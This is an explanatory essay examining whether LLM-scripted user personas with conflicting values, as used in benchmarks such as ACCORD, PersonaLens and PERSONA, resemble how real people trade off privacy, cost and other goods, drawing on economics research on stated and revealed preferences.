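# Do scripted user personas with conflicting values resemble how real people hold tradeoffs?

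## What is a scripted persona, and what would it mean for one to hold tradeoffs as a person does?

A scripted persona is a written description of an invented user that a developer puts into a large language model's prompt (the text the model works from). The model answers questions or makes choices as that user would. Some descriptions are a line long, such as "I am a woman. I have 2 kids" and "You are a conservative person", both collected in *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025). Others are short stories, like the one in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) about a shopper called Yusuf, who stands on a packed subway train, anxious about botching an exchange, and types with one hand on a cracked screen.

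Product designers and marketers have written personas since the 2000s to keep a particular type of user in mind. A language model can play a persona in conversation, and researchers often write personas for this purpose to study personalization, which means adapting an assistant's responses to known or inferred information about a user. Batzner and colleagues reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 to 2025 that used such personas, and personalization was the main task in 44% of them. Only 35% of the papers discussed how representative their personas were.

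### From a description to an assistant

Real users are slow and costly to recruit, so developers let an assistant practice on a user simulator, a language model that plays the user in a conversation, usually following a scripted persona. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used simulators to test 20 assistants on 806 tasks, from medical consultation to travel planning. Each task has several personas. Only the simulator receives the persona card, which contains a description, some traits and a list of needs. The assistant learns about the user only from what the simulator types. Afterwards, another model reads the conversation and gives a credit of 1, 0.5 or 0 for each need the user voiced.

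In travel planning, the assistants averaged 97.69 points out of 100 with a "skeptical comparer" and 63.93 with a "concise decider", who wants a brief recommendation and then a chance to respond. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how common concise deciders are, so it is unclear how much fixing this apparent weakness would matter. They also audited the simulators, and about 96% of conversations passed in the five domains with an overall verdict. A pass means that the simulator kept to its card and to the facts of the task, but it doesn't show that a human with those traits would have behaved the same way.

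Developers can also use simulated users to train an assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), the simulator receives a goal and, in one variant, a persona line drawn at random from a pool, such as "Be Impatient: Expect fast, to-the-point answers". It talks with the assistant for up to five exchanges. Two other models, which can see the goal, score the conversation from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning then makes the assistant's high-scoring behavior more likely. Because the simulator responds to every reply, the assistant learns to handle the reactions that the simulator produces. A simulator doesn't need a script, and Suh and colleagues trained another one on messages that real users had typed. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes a second way that personas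 reach assistants, in which synthetic populations supply the judgments and feedback that developers used to ask people for.

A digital twin, by contrast, is a simulated respondent built from one real person's recorded answers or interview. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey. The fullest twins used 38 demographic facts and answers to 728 other questions, and the researchers held back 183 more questions to test whether each twin would answer them as the real person had. One prompt in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) opens with the respondent's past survey answers, then sets out new questions and tells the model to answer "as if you were taking this survey".

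A twin's answer can be wrong because the real person it is based on has given the true one, but an invented user is based on no one, so we can fault its answers only for contradicting the script.

### Caring about something and trading it

A tradeoff is how much of one valued thing a person gives up for more of another. It is easy to confuse with an attitude. Castro reported in *Survey* that about 80% of Americans wanted online services to collect less of their data when the question mentioned no cost, and one in four still wanted this if it meant paying a subscription. A persona's script can also include an attitude without a tradeoff. Yusuf's task notes describe him as "shy, rigid" and mention an address he does not want to reveal, but they don't specify what he would give up to keep it private.

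Researchers can estimate the price at which people would share their data by asking for their stated preferences, which are what people say they want or would choose. Prince and Wallsten (2020), in *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?*, asked people in six countries to choose between hypothetical services that differed in what data they shared and what they paid the user. An illustration in the Technology Policy Institute's *Citizens Around the World Have Similar Data Privacy Preferences, At Least Relatively* offers the same bank account with or without $2.00 a month for letting the bank share data. Someone who accepts the payment has a price of $2.00 or less, and many such answers at different payments narrow it down. On average, people wanted $1.82 a month to let a company share their location and $8.44 to let it share their bank balance.

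A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. In *How Much is Location Privacy Worth?*, Danezis, Lewis and Anderson used deception to get closer to measuring one. They pretended to recruit volunteers for a month of location tracking and asked each applicant how much pay they would require. The applicants were still only naming a figure, but they thought they would be bound by it.

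Both methods assume that a person already has a set rate at which they would trade one thing for another. A constructed preference, by contrast, is one that a person forms while answering or choosing, so it depends partly on how the question is worded. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people generally construct their preferences in this way, from more basic reasons and values.

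### Two weights and an exchange rate

The simplest way to give a persona a tradeoff is to give it weights and add:

U = w_p × privacy + w_c × convenience

U stands for utility, a number used to rank the options, and the persona takes the option with the higher U. Suppose a shopping app offers a monthly discount to users who share their location. Privacy is 1 if the location stays private and 0 if the app gets it. Each dollar of the monthly discount counts as one unit of convenience. In this example, the weight on privacy, w_p, is 6 and the weight on convenience, w_c, is 2.

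Refusing is worth 6 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 6. Accepting a discount of d dollars is worth 6 × 0 + 2 × d = 2d. The persona accepts when 2d is more than 6, so it takes any discount above $3. For other weights, the threshold is w_p / w_c. This ratio is the exchange rate, the number of dollars that makes up for losing a month of location privacy. Weights of 60 and 20 have the same ratio, so they lead to the same decisions.

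A ratio needs units, though, such as dollars or minutes saved. If a script rates privacy 9 out of 10 and convenience 3 out of 10, the ratio is 3, but the model has to choose the exchange rate itself unless the script's author specified the units.

Transport economists use the same formula to work back from choices to weights. For Transport Scotland's *Effects of Park and Ride Supply and Pricing on Public Transport Demand*, analysts asked travelers to choose between train and bus at various times and fares, then estimated the weights that best explained their answers. Among rail commuters, a minute in the vehicle had a weight of −0.0423 and a penny of cost −0.0114, so a minute was worth 3.71 pence. Because the formula is additive, the fortieth minute is worth the same as the first. The analysts note that most studies use this form by default, so its popularity is weak evidence that people's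 tradeoffs actually follow it.

People also waver, and the usual remedy is to add random error. In the standard version (the logit model) the chance of accepting the discount is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_c × d − w_p))

With weights of 6 and 2, the persona accepts a $2 discount 12% of the time, a $3 discount half the time, and a $4 discount 88% of the time. The size of the weights now matters as well as their ratio. With weights of 60 and 20, the persona still switches at $3, but it almost always accepts $4. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that AI systems that learn from human choices commonly assume a model of this kind, called Boltzmann rationality.

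### Four tests

Anyone who describes a person with this formula makes four assumptions, and a researcher can test each one on both personas and people. To resemble people, a persona has to pass the tests that people pass and fail the ones they fail, by similar margins.

**Does a persona's self-description match its choices?** In the formula, the same two weights produce what the persona says about itself and what it picks. One way to check this is to ask the persona its price, then make offers above and below it. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for personality traits, such as assertiveness and respectfulness, in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. Their simulated user fills in an 18-item questionnaire about itself, then picks options in 30 situations and writes free answers to 18 prompts. For 75 fictional characters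 and public figures, the correlation between self-description and behavior rose from 0.74, when the model worked from raw dialogue, to 0.92, when the prompt stated the traits outright. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.) Zhang and colleagues say that their measure does not establish that the simulator resembles real people. It couldn't, because if real people's self-descriptions match their behavior only loosely, a simulator that scores 0.92 is more consistent than they are.

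**Does the exchange rate stay the same when the wording or default changes?** U doesn't include whether the sharing box is already ticked, so a persona that wants $3 should want $3 either way. Real people's valuations may depend on the default. *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2023) reports an experiment in which an opt-out default lowered the value people put on their Facebook data by 14–22% compared with opt-in. The same drop would lower the persona's $3 to between $2.34 and $2.58.

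**Will the person trade at all?** A script which says that privacy matters enormously could describe someone who would give it up for a large discount, someone who would refuse any discount, or someone who can't rank the options. The first person has a weight on cost, w_c, above zero, so some discount is big enough. Raising the weight on privacy, w_p, from 6 to 6,000 raises the price to $3,000 a month, but the person would still accept it. The second may have lexicographic preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* describe as giving one good absolute priority, so that no amount of the other makes up for losing any of it. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function can represent such preferences. For the third, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the case of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty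 and a secure life in a country without political freedom. This person may prefer neither, yet not regard the two as equal. An assistant that mistakes a refusal on principle for a high price will keep making better offers.

With a single w_p, the tradeoff on one issue must predict the tradeoff on another. Prince and Wallsten's averages don't fit this easily, since people asked more than four times as much to share their bank balance as to share their location. The formula could account for that gap by counting a bank balance as a larger amount of privacy, but then whoever asks the most for one kind of data should also ask the most for the others. This fails at the level of countries. German respondents wanted $15.43 a month for their bank balance, the most of any country, but they asked much less for fingerprint data than respondents in several other countries did. Prices also depended on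 who held the data. In all six countries, people wanted more from their wireless carrier than from other platforms for sharing the same contacts or location.

National averages can't show how closely one person's tradeoffs are related to each other. For attitudes, at least, there is evidence that a simulated person's views are easier to predict from one another than a real person's. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. They then estimated the effective number of independent dimensions along which the answers varied. This number would be 1 if all 15 answers varied together perfectly, and could reach 15 if they were unrelated. It was 9.67 for the humans and just over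 5 for each of two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini.

### Average, spread and individuals

Suppose a simulation does produce prices for location data. There are still several ways for those prices to resemble the real ones. Here are three real people, with invented figures, and three attempts to simulate them:

| Monthly price for sharing location | Person A | Person B | Person C | Average |
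|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | $1 | $2 | $6 | $3 |
| Everyone at the average | $3 | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| Right prices, wrong people | $6 | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| Right order, all too high | $3 | $4 | $8 | $5 |

Putting everyone at $3 gets the average right but loses the spread. Shuffling the prices keeps the average and the spread but assigns prices to the wrong people. In the last row, the simulation correctly predicts who wants more than whom, and by how much, but gets the average wrong.

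Kinzinger and Hartmann accordingly report three measures for their twins: how close each answer comes to the human's, whether the twins reproduce who scores higher than whom, and how the twins' spread compares with the humans'. Closeness makes the twins look best. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answers 6 where its human answered 5 still scores 0.833, so a model does fairly well by staying near the average human answer to each question (the item mean). One model scored 0.762 with the fullest description and about 0.65 with an empty one, though with the empty one it could not tell people apart at all.

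Suchecki and Florès found the same split. Their synthetic answers correlated at 0.59 or 0.55, depending on the model, with the estimated average answer of people who share a profile. The real participants' answers correlated with that average at only 0.44, because people differ from others with the same profile. But the correlation between synthetic answers and those of the particular people they were based on was only 0.28 or 0.26, depending on the model. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) makes the general point that matching aggregate results does not show that personas reproduce individual answers or the relations between subgroups.

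How much this matters depends on the use. A company choosing one default setting for all its customers needs only the average. A set of test users also needs the spread, or it will leave out the person who wants $6. Personalization depends on the deviation, the difference between one person's answer and the item mean, but an invented persona has no real person's deviation to match.

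## How are conflicting values written into synthetic user profiles?

A synthetic persona's tradeoffs come partly from what its author wrote and partly from what the language model fills in. Designers who write conflict into profiles mean different things by it: a clash between two types of person, a contradiction within one profile, a wish that no shop can fulfil, or a taste that holds in the morning but not in the evening. Few of these designs make the user give up some of one valued thing to get more of another.

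### Opposed pairs

The simplest design takes two opposite values and gives the user one of them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, built the 4,652-item Value Conflict Dilemma dataset this way. It has four pairs: risk-taking or risk-averse, competitive or collaborative, immediate or delayed gratification, and intuitive or analytical. Each side has a short description with a strength and a weakness. Risk-averse people, for instance, are reliable in a crisis but may miss chances to grow.

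GPT-4o wrote the items from a template that requires a realistic situation from everyday or professional life and two to five options, all "reasonable and appealing in different ways", without naming the values at stake. GPT-4o also labels each option with the side of the value conflict it reflects. In a hypothetical item, a nurse might choose between a salaried hospital job, labeled risk-averse, and a share in a friend's new clinic, labeled risk-taking.

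Human annotators checked 200 scenarios, agreed with more than 98% of the labels, and confirmed that nearly every option fits only one side of its pair. One-sided options are easy to score, but they leave out compromises, such as keeping the hospital job and working at the clinic on Saturdays. Those are the options that would show a tradeoff, because the nurse would accept some risk in return for some gain.

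Wang and colleagues then trained models on both sides of each item at once. The training loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is the average over all items of

L = λ₊ × [−log P(y₊ | x, p₊)] + λ₋ × [−log P(y₋ | x, p₋)]

Here x is the scenario, p₊ and p₋ are the two opposed preferences, and y₊ and y₋ are the answers that match them. P is the probability the model gives to an answer. Suppose the model gives the clinic 80% when the prompt describes a risk-taker, but the hospital only 50% when the prompt describes someone risk-averse. With both λs set to 1 and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.223 + 0.693, or about 0.92. Training can lower the loss most by raising the 50%.

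Training uses pairs because a model trained on one side tends to give that side's answer to everybody. After ordinary training on one side only, a small model (Qwen2.5-3B) picked a matching option 85% of the time when prompted for that side and 35% of the time when prompted for the other. Paired training brought these to 88% and 82%. The λs set how much each half of an item counts in training. Although they look like the weights on privacy and convenience in the utility formula, they don't describe any user.

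The top accuracy given in the paper's abstract, 96.67%, comes from a different dataset, where the pairs concern an AI system's own habits, such as making things up or checking the evidence. Ordinary training on the same pairs reached the same score. On Value Conflict Dilemma, the best average was 88.88%. On both datasets, an answer is correct if the chosen option carries the label of the side named in the prompt. The score therefore measures agreement with labels and doesn't reflect anyone's own choices, since even the annotators judged labels rather than saying what they would do.

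Scoring by label also leaves no room for limits on a persona's values. If the risk-taking nurse turns down the clinic because she would have to mortgage her house, her answer counts as an error, though a real risk-taker would presumably also find some gambles too big. Wang and colleagues argue mathematically that training on both ends of a pair should also help with preferences in between, but the correct answer on their multiple-choice test is always one end or the other. They acknowledge that many human values are less binary than their pairs.

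### Profiles without contradictions

Other designers try to keep conflict out of their profiles. *PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania et al., 2025) contains 1,500 profiles for testing how well assistants personalize. The demographic details, such as age and country, come from 1,500 real participants in PRISM, an earlier study of people's AI preferences. Claude 3 Sonnet generated everything else: preferences in up to 20 domains, from alarms to travel, and summaries of past conversations with an assistant.

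One sample profile describes a Canadian man of 35 to 44 who works full-time and has never married. He likes action, science fiction, comedy, thrillers and crime films, and his favorites include Tom Hanks and Christopher Nolan. He goes only on weekends, in the evening or late at night, to standard or IMAX theaters, and wants a reclining seat in a middle row or on the aisle. According to his history, he has started asking about discounted tickets.

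Some nights he can have all of this. But suppose the only theater with reclining seats charges full price. His profile doesn't rank his preferences or put prices on them, so whether he would pay depends on the model playing him.

Zhao and colleagues wanted the preferences to fit the demographics and each other. They read 100 random profiles themselves, then used Claude 3 Sonnet to look for preferences or values that were "mutually exclusive, incompatible, or contradictory", within or across domains. It flagged 11 profiles. Zhao and colleagues reviewed these by hand and changed none, because they considered them "valid representations of complex human preferences".

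That was a sensible decision, but 11 is a small number if wanting incompatible things is normal. It may be small because the same model wrote and checked the profiles. The checker's definition also covers both contradictions and tradeoffs. A vegetarian whose favorite restaurant is a steakhouse may well be a mistake, but someone who wants a cheap flight and a wide seat just has a tradeoff to make. Removing both kinds of conflict leaves users who will rarely face a hard choice.

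The profiles also vary less on some preferences than their number suggests. Zhao and colleagues calculated an evenness score for each preference, which is 1 if the profiles are spread equally over the possible values and 0 if they are all the same. Preferences about layovers scored 1.00, but reading frequency scored 0.03, so almost all the invented users read equally often. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lopsided results to real-world patterns, such as the popularity of window seats. That explanation can't be tested with the evenness score, which compares the profiles with an equal split, not with real travelers or readers.

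A model can drift from the profile it is playing even when the profile itself is consistent. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, describe simulated patients with depression who cheer up after a single reply, and simulated students who abandon their learning style for one that is easier to teach. To prevent this, the researchers used consistency as the reward in reinforcement learning. A judge model gives each line the simulator writes a 1 if it fits the persona and a 0 if it doesn't. Training raised consistency over the original model by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students.

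This fixes a real problem, since nobody can learn much about therapy from a patient who is cured by one kind sentence. But the judge may not be able to distinguish drift from persuasion. For example, an assistant might tell a persona who never shares her location that the app deletes the data after an hour. A real person might reasonably agree to share, but a simulator that agrees risks a score of 0. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize justified changes of mind. It is also unclear how well anyone can define consistency, because their human raters agreed with each other only about 70% of the time on whether a line was consistent.

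### Rules for revealing preferences

*ACCORD* (2026) puts the conflict into the conversation. It is a set of 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios in which an assistant has to find out what a simulated user wants and then buy or book it. In one of them, a shopper with lactose intolerance and gluten sensitivity wants protein powder for at most $45. The other preferences show the four types that the benchmark uses:

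| Preference | Type | What the simulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Dairy-free, gluten-free | Hard | Mentions it when asked, and insists on it |
| No genetically modified ingredients | Soft | Admits to being flexible once the assistant reports difficulty; satisfaction is 4 out of 10 if unmet |
| Strawberry flavor | Unachievable | Settles for vanilla once the assistant reports that strawberry is unavailable |
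| Pack of 19 servings | Triggered | Mentions it only if the assistant brings up that size |

Another model compares every reply with these instructions. If the reply breaks them, the simulator tries again, up to five times. Even so, in the researchers' tests, GPT-5.1, the model they used as the simulator, revealed triggered preferences in only 78% of the shopping cases and 75% of the travel cases where it should have. Assistants scored below 0.3 out of 1 on triggered preferences in the shopping scenarios, which may be partly because the simulated shopper sometimes failed to reveal them.

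The 4 out of 10 for failing on genetic modification is the nearest thing to a tradeoff in any of these scripts. The assistant's score is the average over all six preferences for the powder, including the budget. A powder that fails only on genetic modification scores (5 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.90. One that costs $46 but is otherwise perfect scores 5/6 = 0.83. A powder that contains dairy also scores 0.83, although it would make this shopper ill. The average treats going one dollar over budget and containing dairy as equally bad, regardless of how the shopper would weigh them.

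The shopper also never has to weigh these preferences against each other. The scenario writer starts from a product in a simulated store and works backwards to preferences that it meets, so the assistant only has to find the powder that satisfies everything, with vanilla in place of strawberry. The travel scenarios likewise have one best option for each booking. In one scenario, the user wants an upgrade to business class for under $150 but will pay up to $200 if necessary. This does put a price on the upgrade, but the limit stays at $200 whether the flight takes two hours or ten.

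Triggered preferences are meant to capture wants that people form during the conversation, which would make them constructed preferences. In the simulator, though, they exist from the start and the rules only hide them. The simulated traveler will reveal the same preference however the assistant describes the flight, while a traveler who really made up her mind on the spot might have been swayed by the description. *ACCORD* warns that real users are noisier and may not fit its four types.

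*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants' memories by spreading conflicts over time. A language model turns a short persona into a full profile, with fixed facts, circumstances that can change, and preferences that depend on conditions. It then writes a series of conversations dated between January 2022 and December 2025. A user might mention in one conversation that she likes coffee in the morning, and in a later one that she likes milk in the evening. The assistant has to say when she prefers milk, and only one answer is correct.

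This catches the easy mistake of concluding that the user has switched from coffee to milk. Once the assistant knows the conditions, the preferences no longer conflict, because she can have coffee without giving up milk. She would face a tradeoff only if the kitchen could stock just one drink.

Tao and colleagues also let users contradict themselves about fixed facts, such as their birthplace, and the benchmark labels the later statement false. When a user's home or job changes, it labels the later statement true. The users' preferences don't change. An assistant talking to a real person gets no such labels. If someone says in March that she would never share her location and in June that she doesn't mind, the assistant can't look up whether she changed her mind or was thinking of a different app.

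### Profiles from census records

All of these designs leave open whether the invented users together look like a population. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025) tried to match the US population. They drew demographic attributes from the Census Bureau's files of individual survey responses and had GPT-4 remove combinations that seemed inconsistent, about 8.5% of the total. They added personality traits using the results of a published personality inventory, and took core values and quirks from a list they compiled by hand. GPT-4 then wrote the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle. This produced 1,586 personas.

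A designer can use census files to estimate how many divorced nurses over 50 there are, but not what such a nurse would accept in return for her location data. Matching the profiles to the population therefore covers their demographics but not their values. Filtering may also remove some real but unusual people, because the profiles GPT-4 labels inconsistent are not necessarily rare.

To create a persona's preferences, GPT-4 first answers a question without seeing the persona, then rewrites its answer to suit the persona's values. The dataset records that the persona prefers the rewritten answer, which is a strong assumption. Castricato and colleagues produced 317,200 such pairs. When they had a model play the personas and choose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time. This result gives only limited support for the assumption, because they used GPT-4 both to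 write the answers and to evaluate them.

Eighty human participants also each received one persona and answered ten questions as that persona would. GPT-4's choices agreed well with theirs, with a Cohen's kappa mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So people and GPT-4 interpret a description in much the same way. But the participants were also playing a role, so finding out whether a 52-year-old who values independence really prefers these answers would require asking such a person.

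### Users made of weights

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, object to persona prompts altogether. They consider it reductive to predict what people like from their race, age or profession, and they also argue that the resulting preferences are too similar. Their own simulated users have no biography. Each one is a list of ten weights on ten reward models, which are models trained to score answers as human raters would:

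R(x, y) = w₁ × RM₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀ × RM₁₀(x, y)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and the user prefers whichever answer has the highest total. This is the additive utility formula again, with ten reward model scores in place of privacy and convenience. It does contain tradeoffs, since a high score from one reward model can make up for a low score from another. But the scores don't correspond to named values, so nobody can look at a user's ten weights and work out how much privacy she would give up for a discount.

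Zollo and colleagues had 1,000 persona-prompted users and 1,000 weighted users, all simulated, choose among eight answers to each prompt. A majority of the persona-prompted users chose the same answer on close to 90% of prompts, compared with only about half for the weighted users. At least five of the eight answers were some user's favorite on roughly 30% of prompts with persona-prompted users and 60% with weighted users.

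According to the abstract, persona prompts give homogeneous preferences "relative to humans", but this experiment compares them with other simulated users. The persona prompts were also at a disadvantage. A single reward model did all of their scoring, with the persona added to the prompt, and a model built to score answers may not be good at playing characters. The variety among the weighted users depends on a chosen parameter, α, of the Dirichlet distribution from which their weights are randomly drawn. If α is very small, each user follows a single reward model almost exclusively, and if it is large, every user blends all ten and the users become alike. The experiment does not show which value of α matches the variety among real people.

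Zollo and colleagues compared their synthetic users' opinions with those of real people in several demographic groups. The users scored 0.83 or 0.84 out of 1 for representativeness, but ada, an old and small OpenAI model, scored 0.81 to 0.83, so the measure hardly distinguishes them. Suchecki and Florès provide better evidence for the worry that synthetic users may be too uniform. The attitudes of their real survey participants varied along nearly twice as many dimensions as those of their synthetic counterparts. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users depict human behavior accurately.

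A designer can also draw the variety directly from real people, as Kinzinger and Hartmann did with their digital twins. The values in such a profile come from a real person, but the profile still doesn't describe a tradeoff if the questionnaire covered only attitudes.

### Why use scripts at all?

Scripted users are still popular for good reasons, the best of which is that a script comes with an answer key. If an assistant recommends vanilla protein powder to a real customer, a researcher has to ask her whether the recommendation was good, and she may not be sure herself. With a scripted customer, the researcher can check the script. Scripts also let researchers set traps. For every unachievable preference in its travel scenarios, *ACCORD* adds a decoy that meets all of the user's other wishes but not the fallback, so an assistant that never asked about the fallback can't find the right booking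 by luck.

Scripted users also give developers more control over comparisons. A developer who wants to know which of five assistants is best needs them to face the same users, and real users get tired, learn from the first assistant, or leave. Castricato and colleagues make this point about PRISM, the study that supplied the demographics for PersonaLens. PRISM's participants judged the answers that models gave at the time, and they aren't available to judge a new model's answers, as scripted users would be. Scripted users are also cheap enough to use in numbers that no laboratory could recruit. Zhao and colleagues have 122,133 combinations of user and task.

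A company can also publish the profiles of invented users, including their diagnoses and debts, without asking anyone's permission, because no real person's private life is exposed. This advantage shrinks as profiles become more realistic. The demographics in PersonaLens and the census attributes in PERSONA came from real people's answers, although researchers had already released both for public use. A digital twin may contain hundreds of one person's answers.

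Zollo and colleagues defend simulated users more generally by comparing them to ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Few people need a computer to distinguish 120 breeds of dog, but methods that did well on ImageNet also did well on useful tasks. Simulated users might likewise be a good training ground even if they aren't realistic.

I think this defense works only for some skills. An assistant can learn from a script to ask about the budget, remember the reply, and notice when two wishes can't both be met. But it can't learn how far over budget people will actually go, because the scriptwriter made that number up or left it out. To make any claim about that, a developer has to compare the personas with real people, and most of the papers that Batzner and colleagues reviewed didn't even discuss whether their personas were representative.

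### What each design assumes about tradeoffs

The differences are easiest to see with one case. Take the shopper from the utility example, who shares her location for any monthly discount above $3. The profiles below are invented, but each follows the rules of the design in question:

| Design | What her profile might contain | What happens as the discount rises |
|---|---|---|
| Value Conflict Dilemma | "Privacy-minded", as opposed to "convenience-minded" | Refusing stays correct at any discount |
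| PersonaLens | A liking for privacy and a liking for discounts | The model playing her decides when to accept |
| *ACCORD* | Privacy as a soft preference, 4 out of 10 if unmet; a discount of at least $3 | $4 and $40 count the same, since both meet the minimum |
| MemConflict | Shares her location when traveling, but not at home | Nothing, because only her whereabouts matter |
| PERSONA | Age, job, personality, and "independence" as a core value | GPT-4 decides when she accepts |
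| PersonalLLM | Ten weights on reward models | Her choice may change, at a point that nobody chose |

Value Conflict Dilemma treats a value as a side to take, so it doesn't need a rate at which people trade one value for another. PersonaLens and PERSONA assume that the model has already learned a plausible rate and will apply it to the right person. ACCORD assumes that people want a certain amount of each thing and don't care about getting more, and that all unmet wishes matter about equally. In MemConflict, the relevant circumstances resolve every conflict. PersonalLLM lets enough of any quality its reward models measure make up for a lack of any other, so its users can't refuse a tradeoff on principle.

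The designs also differ in how an assistant's wording can affect the shopper. Value Conflict Dilemma, ACCORD and MemConflict fix what she wants before the assistant speaks, so a question can reveal a preference but can't change it. In PersonaLens and PERSONA, different wording might well change her answer, but the change would depend on how the language model responds to wording, which may or may not match how a person would.

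## Do people act on the preferences they state?

A scripted persona's choices start from a written description, so how closely they resemble a real person's choices depends partly on how well people's statements predict their actions. Many economists have assumed that statements predict behavior poorly, and their standard theory of preference does not use them.

### Trusting choices over words

Older theories of consumer choice started from mental experiences that nobody else can observe, such as the pleasure of eating an apple. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from purchases instead. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded pears, an observer can record that she prefers the apples. The theory only requires her to be consistent, so she shouldn't buy the pears on another day when she could have had the apples. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya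 Sen* explains that this consistency depends only on her choices, not her motives.

For the shopper who wants $3 a month for her location, this means watching which discounts she accepts, without asking her anything. Economists also had a reason to avoid asking, since self-reports usually lack the real consequences that behavior has (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008, *How are Preferences Revealed?*).

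The economist Amartya Sen doubted that choices reveal preferences so easily. In one of his examples, a polite guest won't take the last apple from a bowl but will take one if there are two. The guest's choices imply a preference for nothing over an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second. Manners explain the apparent contradiction, but a theory that infers preferences from choices alone leaves them out.

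Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, made a similar point with the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both stay silent because they think betrayal is wrong. An observer who infers preferences from choices would conclude that each likes silence best, though each might still prefer the shorter sentence. Sen thought economists had exaggerated how hard it is to learn what people want by asking them, and underrated how hard it is to interpret their behaviour.

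Beshears and colleagues add that choices can be mistakes. They distinguish revealed preferences from normative ones, which represent a person's actual interests, and list five things that can make the two differ: defaults, complexity, inexperience, marketing, and delayed consequences. Their evidence on defaults comes from four American companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% were in the plan six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically but let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in it. The change in enrollment method probably didn't change how much so many employees cared about their retirement.

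Delay can even give one person two opposite revealed preferences. Suppose an errand costs 4 units of effort on the day and brings 6 units of benefit the day after, and a person gives everything later than today half weight. When she plans the errand for next week, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future:

−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1

So she plans to do it. When the day comes, the cost counts in full:

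−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

So she puts it off, and may sincerely plan it again for the week after. Something like this seems to have happened at a company where two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those who said this planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Judging by their payroll records alone, they would seem content with how much they were saving.

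Beshears and colleagues want self-reports to have "some standing", but they don't conclude that economists should believe whatever people say. They think a good model of a person should explain both what the person says and what the person does.

### What people say they would pay

Researchers can measure how far people exaggerate by comparing imaginary purchases with real ones. For the real purchases, they need a method that gives people a reason to be honest. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes a common one, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery. A participant names the most she would pay for an item, such as a mug, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she has to buy the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise she can't buy it. Exaggerating can only hurt her. If the mug is worth $8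 to her and she says $12, a draw of $10 makes her overpay by $2.

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when real money is at stake. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3.

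That figure makes the typical gap look larger than it is. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, kept only studies that used the same method for the imaginary and the real payment, which left 83 results from 28 studies. The mean ratio of imaginary to real payment was still 2.60, but a few very large ratios, including one of 25, pulled it up, and the median was only 1.35. The bias grew with the sum. Their model predicts almost none when people say they would pay $10, a ratio of 1.5 at $21.50, and 2 at $32.50. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt found an average bias of 21% across 77 studies, also larger for more valuable products. They had predicted this, since an imaginary purchase doesn't have to fit anyone's budget.

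The two meta-analyses classify methods differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how to ask. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a sum. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, in which people choose among whole products and a researcher works out the value of each feature, had a bias about 10 percentage points higher than direct questions. "Would you pay $20 for this?" counts as a choice for Murphy and colleagues and as a direct question for Schmidt and Bijmolt, so a yes-or-no question about a price could show relatively little bias in both.

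Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people would pay to get something, whereas the price of someone's data is usually the least they would accept to give it up. Murphy and colleagues left out studies of what people would accept because there were too few, and they suspected that two extreme figures from one experiment had driven List and Gallet's result for such studies. Prince and Wallsten's respondents wanted $1.82 a month for their location, but this evidence doesn't justify dividing that figure by 1.35 to get the true price.

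### What people intend to do

Psychologists have studied the broader question of whether people do what they say they intend to do. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behavior across 422 studies. Intentions therefore account for about 28% of the variance in behavior (0.53 squared).

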